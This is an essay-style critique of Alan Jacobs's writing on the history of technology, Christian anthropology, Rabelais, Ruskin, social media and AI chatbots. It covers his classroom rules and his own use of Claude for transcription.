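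His example comes from *Pantagruel*, a comic novel that François Rabelais published around 1532. The giant Gargantua writes to his son, who is studying in Paris, that learning has improved enormously. Gargantua was once considered the most learned man of his century, but he says he would now hardly earn a place among the youngest grammar-school boys. Scholars have recovered Greek and Hebrew, and the world is full of libraries. He credits much of this to printing, which he says people invented by divine inspiration, as they invented artillery at the devil's prompting.

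Jacobs concludes from this that some technologies come to people as gifts and others as curses, and that telling them apart takes discernment. But an invention's origin is a poor guide to its effects. Gutenberg's shop printed indulgences, the church's certificates of remission for sin, and two generations later other printers spread Luther's attack on indulgences. Jacobs is more convincing later in the post, when he says people need to understand what each new technology can do for both good and evil.

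Near the end of the letter, Gargantua warns his son that "science without conscience is but the ruination of the soul". Jacobs thinks this is probably a Latin adage that plays on *scientia* and *conscientia*. He follows the historian Peter Harrison, who explains that *scientia* in the late Middle Ages meant the intellectual virtue of pursuing knowledge with discipline, so the warning covers far more than laboratory science. A person may excel at acquiring knowledge and still use it for vicious ends unless faith, hope and love govern it. Gargantua therefore tells his son to love God and his neighbors and to respect his teachers. By this standard, Oppenheimer was wrong to finish the work before asking whether he ought to want it done.

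Jacobs thinks Rabelais made his characters giants because new technologies had given people huge powers they could not fully control. The giants stumble about and trample things, often comically. This is a good way to read the novel, but it probably isn't why Rabelais chose giants. Gargantua was already a giant in a popular chapbook whose success Rabelais hoped to repeat. Scholars also disagree about whether the letter is sincere or a parody of humanist eloquence. Even if it is sincere, one letter in a comic novel can't establish Jacobs's claim that people in the sixteenth century "widely understood" the link between technology and theology.

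Another reason he wants the history to include an account of human nature is that people keep basing their picture of themselves on their machines. In a short post for The New Atlantis, he quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley, who wrote that machine imagery began to pervade thought in the seventeenth century and that people still tend to see living things as clockwork. The microscope encouraged them to think that only the smallest parts are real.

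Jacobs found a more detailed case in *The Restless Clock*, Jessica Riskin's 2016 history of the idea that living things are machines. In the eighteenth century, Jacques de Vaucanson amazed audiences with a mechanical duck and a mechanical flute player. Denis Diderot then suggested that a philosopher is a sort of harpsichord that can feel and play itself. Jacobs thinks the machines led Diderot to the idea. The 2015 posts needed examples like this, which connect particular devices to a particular philosopher.

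Jacobs overreaches when he turns to the present. He says that the brain "is most definitely not in any way a computer" and that neuroscientists can't recognize that they are using a metaphor. Many of them have considered this objection and hold that the brain literally computes.

### Can novels portray millions of people?

When Jacobs made his proposal, Sacasas pointed out in The Frailest Thing that Leo Marx had already used literature as evidence about technology in *The Machine in the Garden*, a classic study of technology and the pastoral ideal in America. Marx begins with Nathaniel Hawthorne sitting in the woods in 1844, taking notes on the quiet, when a locomotive whistle interrupts him. The scene shows how the whistle affected Hawthorne, which a table of railway mileage would leave out.

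Adam Roberts, the novelist who had offered his history of science fiction in 2015, raised an objection in the comments on the Rabelais post. He said that Gargantua's advice suits life on a human scale, but modern societies are gigantic. The United States had about 320 million people, and Roberts thought novels were bad at portraying more than small groups. He argued that novelists who try to portray a whole society end up treating it as one big family. Émile Zola wrote twenty novels to portray French society, and they are about the Rougons and the Macquarts. Leo Tolstoy's *War and Peace* is mostly about two families. Charles Dickens fills *Bleak House* with strangers from every class, then gradually connects them all and reveals that two of the most distant are mother and daughter.

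Jacobs replied that a story can at least convey what it is like to live in a world too large to comprehend. He suggested that Roberts's own novel *New Model Army* did something like this. He also defended Dickens, who knew about the problem and wrote it into *Bleak House*. In that novel, Mrs. Jellyby neglects her children for the sake of people in Africa whom she will never meet, while Esther Summerson tries to help those around her and slowly widen that circle. Jacobs saw Esther's approach as Dickens's plan for extending family affection to society at a human scale.

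That is a fair defense of novels, but a history of modernity has to explain things that no character experiences, such as why paper became cheap or how a postal network grew. Tolstoy seems to have felt this difficulty, because he kept interrupting *War and Peace* with essays on what moves millions of people. Novels can help with the second and third parts of Jacobs's plan, but he will also need economic and technical records for the first part, the growth of technological power.

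Roberts thought the problem of scale had become worse. Manufacturers design cars to keep apart, so many models can share the road, but social media is meant to connect people, so everyone ends up on the same platform. He and Jacobs compared social media users to untrained pilots of the giant robots in the film *Pacific Rim*. In 2018 Jacobs told the magazine *America* that he was working on a theological anthropology for an age in which people feel both hugely powerful and helpless before technocrats. He thought theologians had not met this need and that novelists such as Thomas Pynchon might help.

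### What comes after technopoly

Jacobs (2019) gives stories a larger role in a later essay, *After Technopoly*. He starts from the Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski's distinction between two cores of a culture. In the technological core, people treat things as objects to manipulate or as instruments for manipulating them. This core includes spoons and machines, but also the sciences and most philosophy. The mythical core is the part of experience that comes before such reasoning, where people feel in touch with a reality they did not make and can't test. A myth in this sense may be true. Kołakowski thought the two cores always conflict, because anyone who analyzes a myth has already begun to treat it as an object.

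Jacobs borrows a distinction from the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott between people who act by applying rules and people who act from habits they have learned, like their native language, from those around them. Jacobs argues that a society of rule-followers produces what Postman called technopoly, which then produces people who live by habit and myth. For example, the executives who run a social network calculate that they will profit when users join outrage mobs without thinking, and they do not care whom the users denounce. Jacobs adds that chief executives follow the crowd too.

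He uses this to explain why telling student protesters that they would not like being shouted down themselves rarely works. That objection relies on a rule of equal treatment, but he thinks the protesters are acting on shared habits and a conviction that they are right. He gives no evidence about how protesters form their opinions, though, and many of them can explain theirs.

The essay then returns to Robinson's Mars, where a third settler, Hiroko Ai, founds a religion of the Martian landscape and her enemies drive her followers into hiding. Mars also changes the settlers. As they and their plants adapt, some give up heavy industry and begin to work the land patch by patch, like gardeners. Sax wonders whether terraforming was only the first stage of this change. Jacobs takes hope from the idea that people might pass through technology and arrive at a better myth. He predicts that technopoly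 will eventually collapse because its successes leave people bored, and that it will then need a myth to justify itself. People who have learned from it to live by myth may choose a different one.

Little evidence supports this hope. A year earlier Jacobs had written that nobody could foresee the end of technocracy while the world lasts. It is also unclear how people could choose a myth. If myths come before reasoning, as Kołakowski held, then someone who adopts one as a cure for boredom is using it as a tool, and it belongs to the technological core. Jacobs's theological anthropology has the same problem, since an analysis of intellect and will looks much like the philosophy that Kołakowski put on the technological side. Jacobs partly recognizes this when he suggests near the end that there may be no purely technological core, only a mythical one that sometimes fails to recognize itself.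 He urges readers to learn how to make and receive myths, but he doesn't tell them which myth to choose.

### A partial, prejudiced historian

He is more open about his own commitments in a 2016 post for The New Atlantis, where he calls himself a "partial, prejudiced, and ignorant historian". The phrase comes from the comic history of England that Jane Austen wrote at fifteen. Jacobs says his history will come "from within, and on behalf of," a Christian understanding of the world.

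Whether such a history could persuade non-Christians depends on the claim. A reader of any religion can check whether clean printed texts changed university teaching. Many unbelievers also think people gain power faster than the wisdom to use it. Jacobs counts on this. He told Kehoe that nobody needs any sympathy with Christianity to understand why the five writers were worried, and his original appeal, as The Frailest Thing quotes it, was to people who doubt modernity "out of theological conviction or out of some other conviction". He expects different readers to get different things from the result. He told America that *The Year of Our Lord 1943* might be a "fly caught in amber" for readers interested only in intellectual history, and a cautionary tale for Christians.

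This is a reasonable answer, but it justifies writing "from within" Christianity better than writing "on behalf of" it. Every historian starts from some view of what people are, and Jacobs at least tells readers his. Someone writing on behalf of Christianity is also tempted to leave out whatever hurts its case. Jacobs resisted that temptation in his review of Riskin's book, where he reported that Christian writers helped spread the idea of the human machine in the late seventeenth century because they thought such an intricate mechanism proved the existence of a divine maker. A history written on behalf of Christianity would have to include these writers, even though they helped create the picture of human beings that Jacobs wants to resist.

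Jacobs's fellow believers may be harder to satisfy. *the year of whose lord*, a review in the Christian magazine Comment, questions whether there is one Christian account of the human being to recover. The reviewer points out that Maritain's supposedly universal humanism rested on the Neo-Thomism of early twentieth-century France, and prefers the Protestant theologian Karl Barth, who told an audience in Geneva in 1949 that "there is no Christian style of life", only different styles in different ages. Barth would probably have objected to Jacobs's second element as well, since he rejected any attempt to reason from human nature up to God. Jacobs could answer that he reasons from Christian teaching down to human nature. He would still have to say whose teaching he means, because Maritain's and Auden's led them to different conclusions about what a Christian could hope for after the war.

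## What does his view imply for new technologies such as chatbots?

*The Devils' Citadel Extended*, a short essay Jacobs published in June 2025, is about the Industrial Revolution but turns to machine learning near the end. It compares two books from the 1940s. One is Giedion's *Mechanization Takes Command*, which Jacobs had admired ten years earlier for its practical knowledge of machines. The other is *Pandaemonium*, named after the devils' capital in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, a collection of quotations that the English filmmaker Humphrey Jennings was still gathering when Giedion's book came out in 1948.

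Giedion called his book an "anonymous history", and Jacobs finds two meanings in the phrase. The book is about humble things that historians tend to ignore, such as kitchens and bathrooms. It also describes a process that nobody chose. Giedion wrote that mechanization is an agent like water or fire, "blind and without direction of its own". Jennings wanted an imaginative history, a record of how the change looked to people who lived through it. Jacobs thinks the most important thing in that record is that these people thought some spirit, rather than a blind process, was driving the machines. They called ironworkers "daemons" and "Genii".

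Jacobs connects the two books through an ambiguity in the word "agent". Philosophers often use it for someone who acts independently, but a secret agent or a literary agent works for somebody else. If mechanization is an agent of the second kind, it can have no direction of its own and still be directed by someone or something else. Jacobs asks who or what that might be, but he doesn't consider the obvious candidates, which are mill owners, investors and governments. Jennings's quotations are good evidence of what the machines were like to watch, but they can't settle the question either, because a person who calls a furnace hand a genie may only be describing the smoke and the glare.

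Jacobs relies most on the Victorian critic John Ruskin, who looked at a locomotive with "amazed awe" and compared it with his own attempts at watercolor. Ruskin wondered what the engine's makers would think of his weak hand, and what he ought to think of them. He wrote that a living skeleton would look clumsy beside the engine "to a careless observer", which Jacobs considers the key phrase. Ruskin founded a drawing school at Oxford in 1871 to get people to look carefully enough to avoid that mistake.

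Ruskin then asks whether there is any "entirely human Art" distinct from the mechanical kind. He has just been painting, so the answer seems to be yes, but Jacobs suspects he meant a harder question, whether people can put machines to genuinely human purposes or machines must follow a logic of their own. Giedion assumed that people could control mechanization if they subordinated everything to human needs, and Jacobs says Ruskin doubted this. But Jacobs admits that the passage is obscure, and its last line suggests a different reading. Ruskin says that despite its fine workmanship the engine can only push and pull and "do oxen's work", which suggests that people could direct it as farmers have directed oxen for thousands of years.

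Jacobs believes the digital revolution is now as complete as the industrial one was by 1886, Jennings's closing date, and that people can no longer reverse it, only assess it and respond. He draws seven lessons from the industrial revolution. The people behind today's machines regard everyone else as resources to exploit or obstacles to remove. A period of confusion will follow, because assessment takes time. Young people need to learn to observe media as carefully as Ruskin's students observed nature, perhaps by starting with clouds and flowers. They should test the spirits, as the First Letter of John advises. Somebody should collect the most revealing responses to the new order, as Jennings did for the old one. People should think mythologically, and charity, in the Christian sense of love for others, should govern whatever they make.

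A new *Pandaemonium* would contribute to the history Jacobs called for in 2015, and it would be far easier to finish than a new work like Needham's. The lesson about exploitation is less convincing, because it answers Ruskin's question about the Genii before anyone has observed carefully.

The lesson about charity comes from the title of Ruskin's book, *The Cestus of Aglaia*. A cestus is a belt, usually Aphrodite's, but Ruskin gave it to Aglaia, one of the Graces and the wife of Vulcan, who stands for labor. The belt inflames desire and sets people against one another when Aphrodite wears it, but brings grace to their work when Aglaia does. Jacobs draws the moral that "the sole criterion of our making is charity", and adds that charity requires grace. He concedes that this looks crazy from one angle, but thinks it may be "just crazy enough to work".

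### Do machines want anything?

This talk of spirits might have surprised readers of the 79 theses on technology that Jacobs posted for debate in 2015. There he criticized Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* who wrote *What Technology Wants*. Jacobs replied that technology wants nothing and that people use it to get what they want. He called it idolatry to pretend otherwise, because the more power people attribute to their tools, the less they keep for themselves.

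Ned O'Gorman, a scholar of communication, disagreed in The Hedgehog Review (2015). "Of course technologies want," he wrote. "The button wants to be pushed." His best example was an Air Force film about the first hydrogen bomb test. The narrator asks the engineer in charge whether he can stop the firing mechanism. The engineer says he can, by pushing a button, but that "a lot of work goes down the drain." He is in control at that moment, but years of earlier decisions have produced a device that makes one choice much easier than the other.

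The Hedgehog Review's *79 Theses on Technology* collects the rest of the exchange. Jacobs answered that nobody can argue with tools because tools want nothing, and that people who forget this talk as though algorithms had no human authors. O'Gorman replied that a trigger can carry so much cultural meaning that it acts powerfully on people.

Jacobs expanded his theses in *Attending to Technology* (The New Atlantis, 2016), where he said he couldn't see how anything could want without a will. He thought the "desire" O'Gorman attributed to a button was only the action its designers had built it to make easy. He said Buster Keaton's fights with a train are funny because the train isn't really disobeying him. He also applied Ruskin's term "pathetic fallacy", the error of attributing feelings to things like sea foam, to the belief that algorithms act by themselves. Nine years later he treated Ruskin's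 description of a locomotive as breathing and serpentlike as a clue to what was driving the Industrial Revolution, though by his own earlier standard that description is also a pathetic fallacy.

He had changed his emphasis in between. *Something Happened By Us* (The New Atlantis, 2022) begins with rioters who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. One of them, Jacob Chansley, wrote from jail about "all that happened to us, around us, and by us". Jacobs says such statements are often excuses, but he wonders whether some are honest reports of a force other than the speaker's own will. He prefers "demon theory" to theories of memes or contagion to explain how ideas spread. Paul writes of principalities and powers in his letter to the Ephesians, and Jacobs calls social media the best agents yet developed for them. He warns readers that their "puny will" cannot defeat these powers by effort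 alone.

It is hard to tell how literally he means this. The essay describes the demonic as a network "with or without demons as such". But in a blog post that appears with *spirits of discouragement*, Jacobs defines Powers as vast transpersonal forces, such as surveillance capitalism and white supremacy, and Demons as their malicious agents. He adds that readers might not believe how literally he means it. The theologian Joe Mangina wrote to correct him for counting Sin and Death among the Powers, arguing that God created the Powers and may redeem them, whereas Sin and Death are corruption itself. Jacobs agreed, and granted that nobody really understands what kind of thing a Power is.

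Jacobs's two senses of "agent" remove the direct contradiction. A social network can serve a Power as a literary agent serves an author, without having desires of its own, though a literary agent, unlike an algorithm, can quit. His view of tools has stayed much the same, but he has less confidence in the people who use them. In his 2016 theses, he wrote that talk of what technology wants is a way of avoiding responsibility, and he recommended the imagination and determination of hackers, who adapt tools to their own purposes. In 2022 he said that determination was not enough. He had already seen the problem in 2016, when Twitter reminded him of Tolkien's Gollum, who hates the magic Ring but has "no will left in the matter".

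It is also unclear what demon theory explains that ordinary incentives do not. An economist can account for much of surveillance capitalism by asking what advertisers pay for, and the answer suggests which laws to change. Jacobs could reply that incentives explain why a company rewards outrage but not why a man feels that his own acts merely happened "by" him. The distinction is fair, but psychologists have long studied crowds and compulsions, and he dismisses their work in a sentence.

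### Into the Old Forest

In *against AI?* (2026), Jacobs says he uses Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, several times a week, and lists recent requests for an Alfredo sauce recipe and a guide to the Chicago Cubs. In an earlier post, he had resolved to refuse any use of AI that he could control. He thought that people who wanted to profit from AI had decisively defeated those who wanted to look after it, and that the brief dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been the defeated side's final attempt to resist. He doesn't mention the resolution in the 2026 post.

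Jacobs has been consistently harsh about AI companies. When Baylor held an AI Week, he complained that they "extract and exploit" by their nature. In his view, they try to make everyone dependent on them, take people's words and images for profit, and damage the environment through their demand for energy. He also found some support for his Oppenheimer Principle in Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's systems and who left Google in 2023. Hinton said that when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about what is technically sweet, thus giving the same motive for his own work as Oppenheimer had.

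Jacobs explains what the products do to people by retelling a story from the musician Brian Eno. Eno once asked Yamaha's engineers to make a synthesizer easier to program, and they told him that nobody programs synthesizers because everyone uses the preset sounds. Jacobs connects this with Borgmann's device paradigm and says that the synthesizer is then using the player's fingers to get its presets played. He compares social media and chatbots to the Old Forest in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the ground keeps steering the hobbits toward the valley they want to avoid until they are too tired to resist. He writes that such technologies "force us to become devices" and advises people to stay out of the forest.

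After a friend objected to the post, Jacobs explained that he was criticizing makers, not users. He accepts presets but objects when a company makes a default the only option, as he says Instagram does with the order of posts. This is a useful test, and chatbots do rather well on it. People can ask a chatbot for almost anything in plain words, and Jacobs used Claude to help write a script that converts his sound files. Eno likewise wanted Yamaha to make a machine that people could program without being experts.

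The danger Jacobs describes is also real because people can lose the habit of solving problems themselves. He quotes an article in *The Atlantic* about a university educator who saw a woman drop an earphone between two train seats and felt an urge to ask ChatGPT how to retrieve it, though nothing prevented him from working that out himself.

Jacobs keeps chatbots out of his classes largely to protect such habits. In *a word to my students*, he says that a rule alone won't work, because even students who mean to obey it will give in once their friends have finished early and gone out. He expects that they will then lie about what they can do, that he will vouch for skills they lack, and that he and his students will spend their time trying to outwit each other. He says that he wants to help them read, write and think better, and that as a teacher and a Christian he must not tempt them. When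 Baylor's provost asked the faculty how they were using AI, Jacobs imagined a culinary school that taught its students to use a meal-kit service, which might work well for them until the company doubled its prices.

He and his colleagues have therefore gone back to paper. Some set handwritten exams, and others have students copy passages into cheap notebooks. Jacobs hands out texts with very wide margins for students to fill with notes, as Luther did. He reports that nearly all his students like the change, because they know it protects them from temptations they could not resist. They are honors students, though, and teachers elsewhere may find it harder. Jacobs had doubted that students could appreciate slow work before it paid off. He imagined a salesman offering a free waxing machine to the boy in *The Karate Kid*, whose training begins with waxing cars.

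Jacobs also welcomes the argument of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology". They mean that it may change the world as much as electricity did but is still a tool that people can and should control. Jacobs likes their view because it counters both utopian and catastrophic predictions and lets people use history to work out how to cope, though he adds that many normal things are very bad.

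This is a good practical reason for wanting a history of technology, but it is hard to combine with the rest of his view. Narayanan and Kapoor are as confident as Giedion was that people can control technology, while Jacobs sided with Ruskin, who doubted it. Jacobs could say that the Powers are normal too, because they have been at work since before Paul wrote about them. But then people will need more than good policy to stay in control.

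### Thinking and its products

In 2025 Jacobs disputed the writer Mary Harrington's description of AI as an extension of human cognition. He wrote that language models perform "the simulation and commodification of the palpable products of cognition". He meant that companies imitate what thinking produces, such as words and images, and sell the imitation. He added that the people who make the models have little discernible interest in thinking itself.

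Jacobs is largely right about what the companies sell, since customers pay for output. But he is too sweeping about what the makers care about, and he soon added some contrary evidence to his own post, from an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei repeats a colleague's saying that models are "grown more than they are built" and says that nobody knows precisely why a model makes the choices it does. He also describes what researchers see when they look inside a model. Those researchers want to know how it reaches its answers, so they are interested in more than the output.

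Amodei's description also weakens the reply Jacobs gave O'Gorman in 2015. People write the program that trains a language model, but not the rules the model ends up following, so the model may do things no designer intended, even if it doesn't want anything.

The word "simulation" may suggest a limit on what models can do, though Jacobs doesn't state one. Such a limit seemed plausible in 2024, when he asked Google's Gemini to summarize Dorothy L. Sayers's detective novel *The Nine Tailors*. The summary included a murdered vicar, a bell with nine tails and a Colonel Mustard, none of which is in the book. He had earlier made a similar point about lawyers who ask ChatGPT for a precedent and get something that only looks like one.

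Mathematics is a harder test, because something that only looks like a proof will fail when a computer checks each step. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers verify mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers. Whether or not Claude was thinking, it helped produce a real proof. Harrington's word "extension" fits this case better than Jacobs's "simulation", since Alpöge supplied early ideas and Claude took them further than he could at first follow.

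The proof also supports part of what Jacobs says. In *The human voice*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) picks out a description of the hypothesis as "proven, but not yet understood", a phrase he considers the signature of the new era. Mathematicians have the proof but still have to do much of the thinking. Jacobs cares about both the product and the thinking, which is why he judges a student's own essay by different standards from one that ChatGPT wrote for the student.

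But Jacobs seems wrong about the timing. In his June 2025 essay, he called machine learning the "wrapping-up operation" of a revolution already won. Sloan, writing two days before the announcement, thought the transformation had "barely begun", and the proof makes Sloan's view much easier to believe.

### Charity and a voice recorder

The English writer Paul Kingsnorth asks other writers to pledge not to use AI in their work, not to support writers who do, and to support people whose work is entirely human. His *Writers Against AI* begins with McLuhan's remark that only a "technological idiot" thinks what counts about a medium is how people use it. Jacobs does think use matters. He dictates ideas into a voice recorder, pastes the automatic transcript into Claude, and tells it to add punctuation, remove repetitions and filler sounds, and leave the rest alone. He believes this keeps to the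 spirit of the pledge but not the letter, and he is "okay with that".

He has also had Claude analyze six years of his journals, about 313,000 words. The analysis found that the unwritten piece he had most often told himself to write was a theology of culture based on Ruskin.

Charity is a reason to approve of the transcription, which helps Jacobs write for other people and deceives nobody, since he has told his readers about it. But he also believes that AI companies exploit the writers whose work they collect, and he is using one company's product. Charity requires him to care about those writers as well as his readers, but it doesn't settle how much harm to them would oblige him to do the punctuation himself. Kingsnorth could appeal to charity to reject the transcription.

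Jacobs's own defense relies on his instruction to leave the text unchanged, which is a rule about authorship, rather than on charity. Illich's idea of convivial tools also gives a clearer answer than charity does. The transcription passes Illich's test because Jacobs chose the purpose and directs the tool. But in his 2016 theses, Jacobs recommended writing by hand because it leaves time for second thoughts before the first ones are complete. That gives him a reason to hesitate, since a speaker who pauses or repeats himself may be having a second thought, and Claude has instructions to remove those pauses and repetitions.

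Charity is a more useful criterion in the classroom, where Jacobs knows the people his decision affects and what he hopes to do for them. If a student dictated an essay and had Claude tidy it in the same way, Jacobs could object without hypocrisy, because he learned to punctuate long ago and the student may not have. A chatbot's user, by contrast, will never meet most of the people involved. Adam Roberts raised this problem of scale about Gargantua's advice to love one's neighbors. The criterion is also about making things, so it applies to Anthropic before Jacobs. Many people with different motives built Claude, and he has no way to judge the spirit in which they built it.
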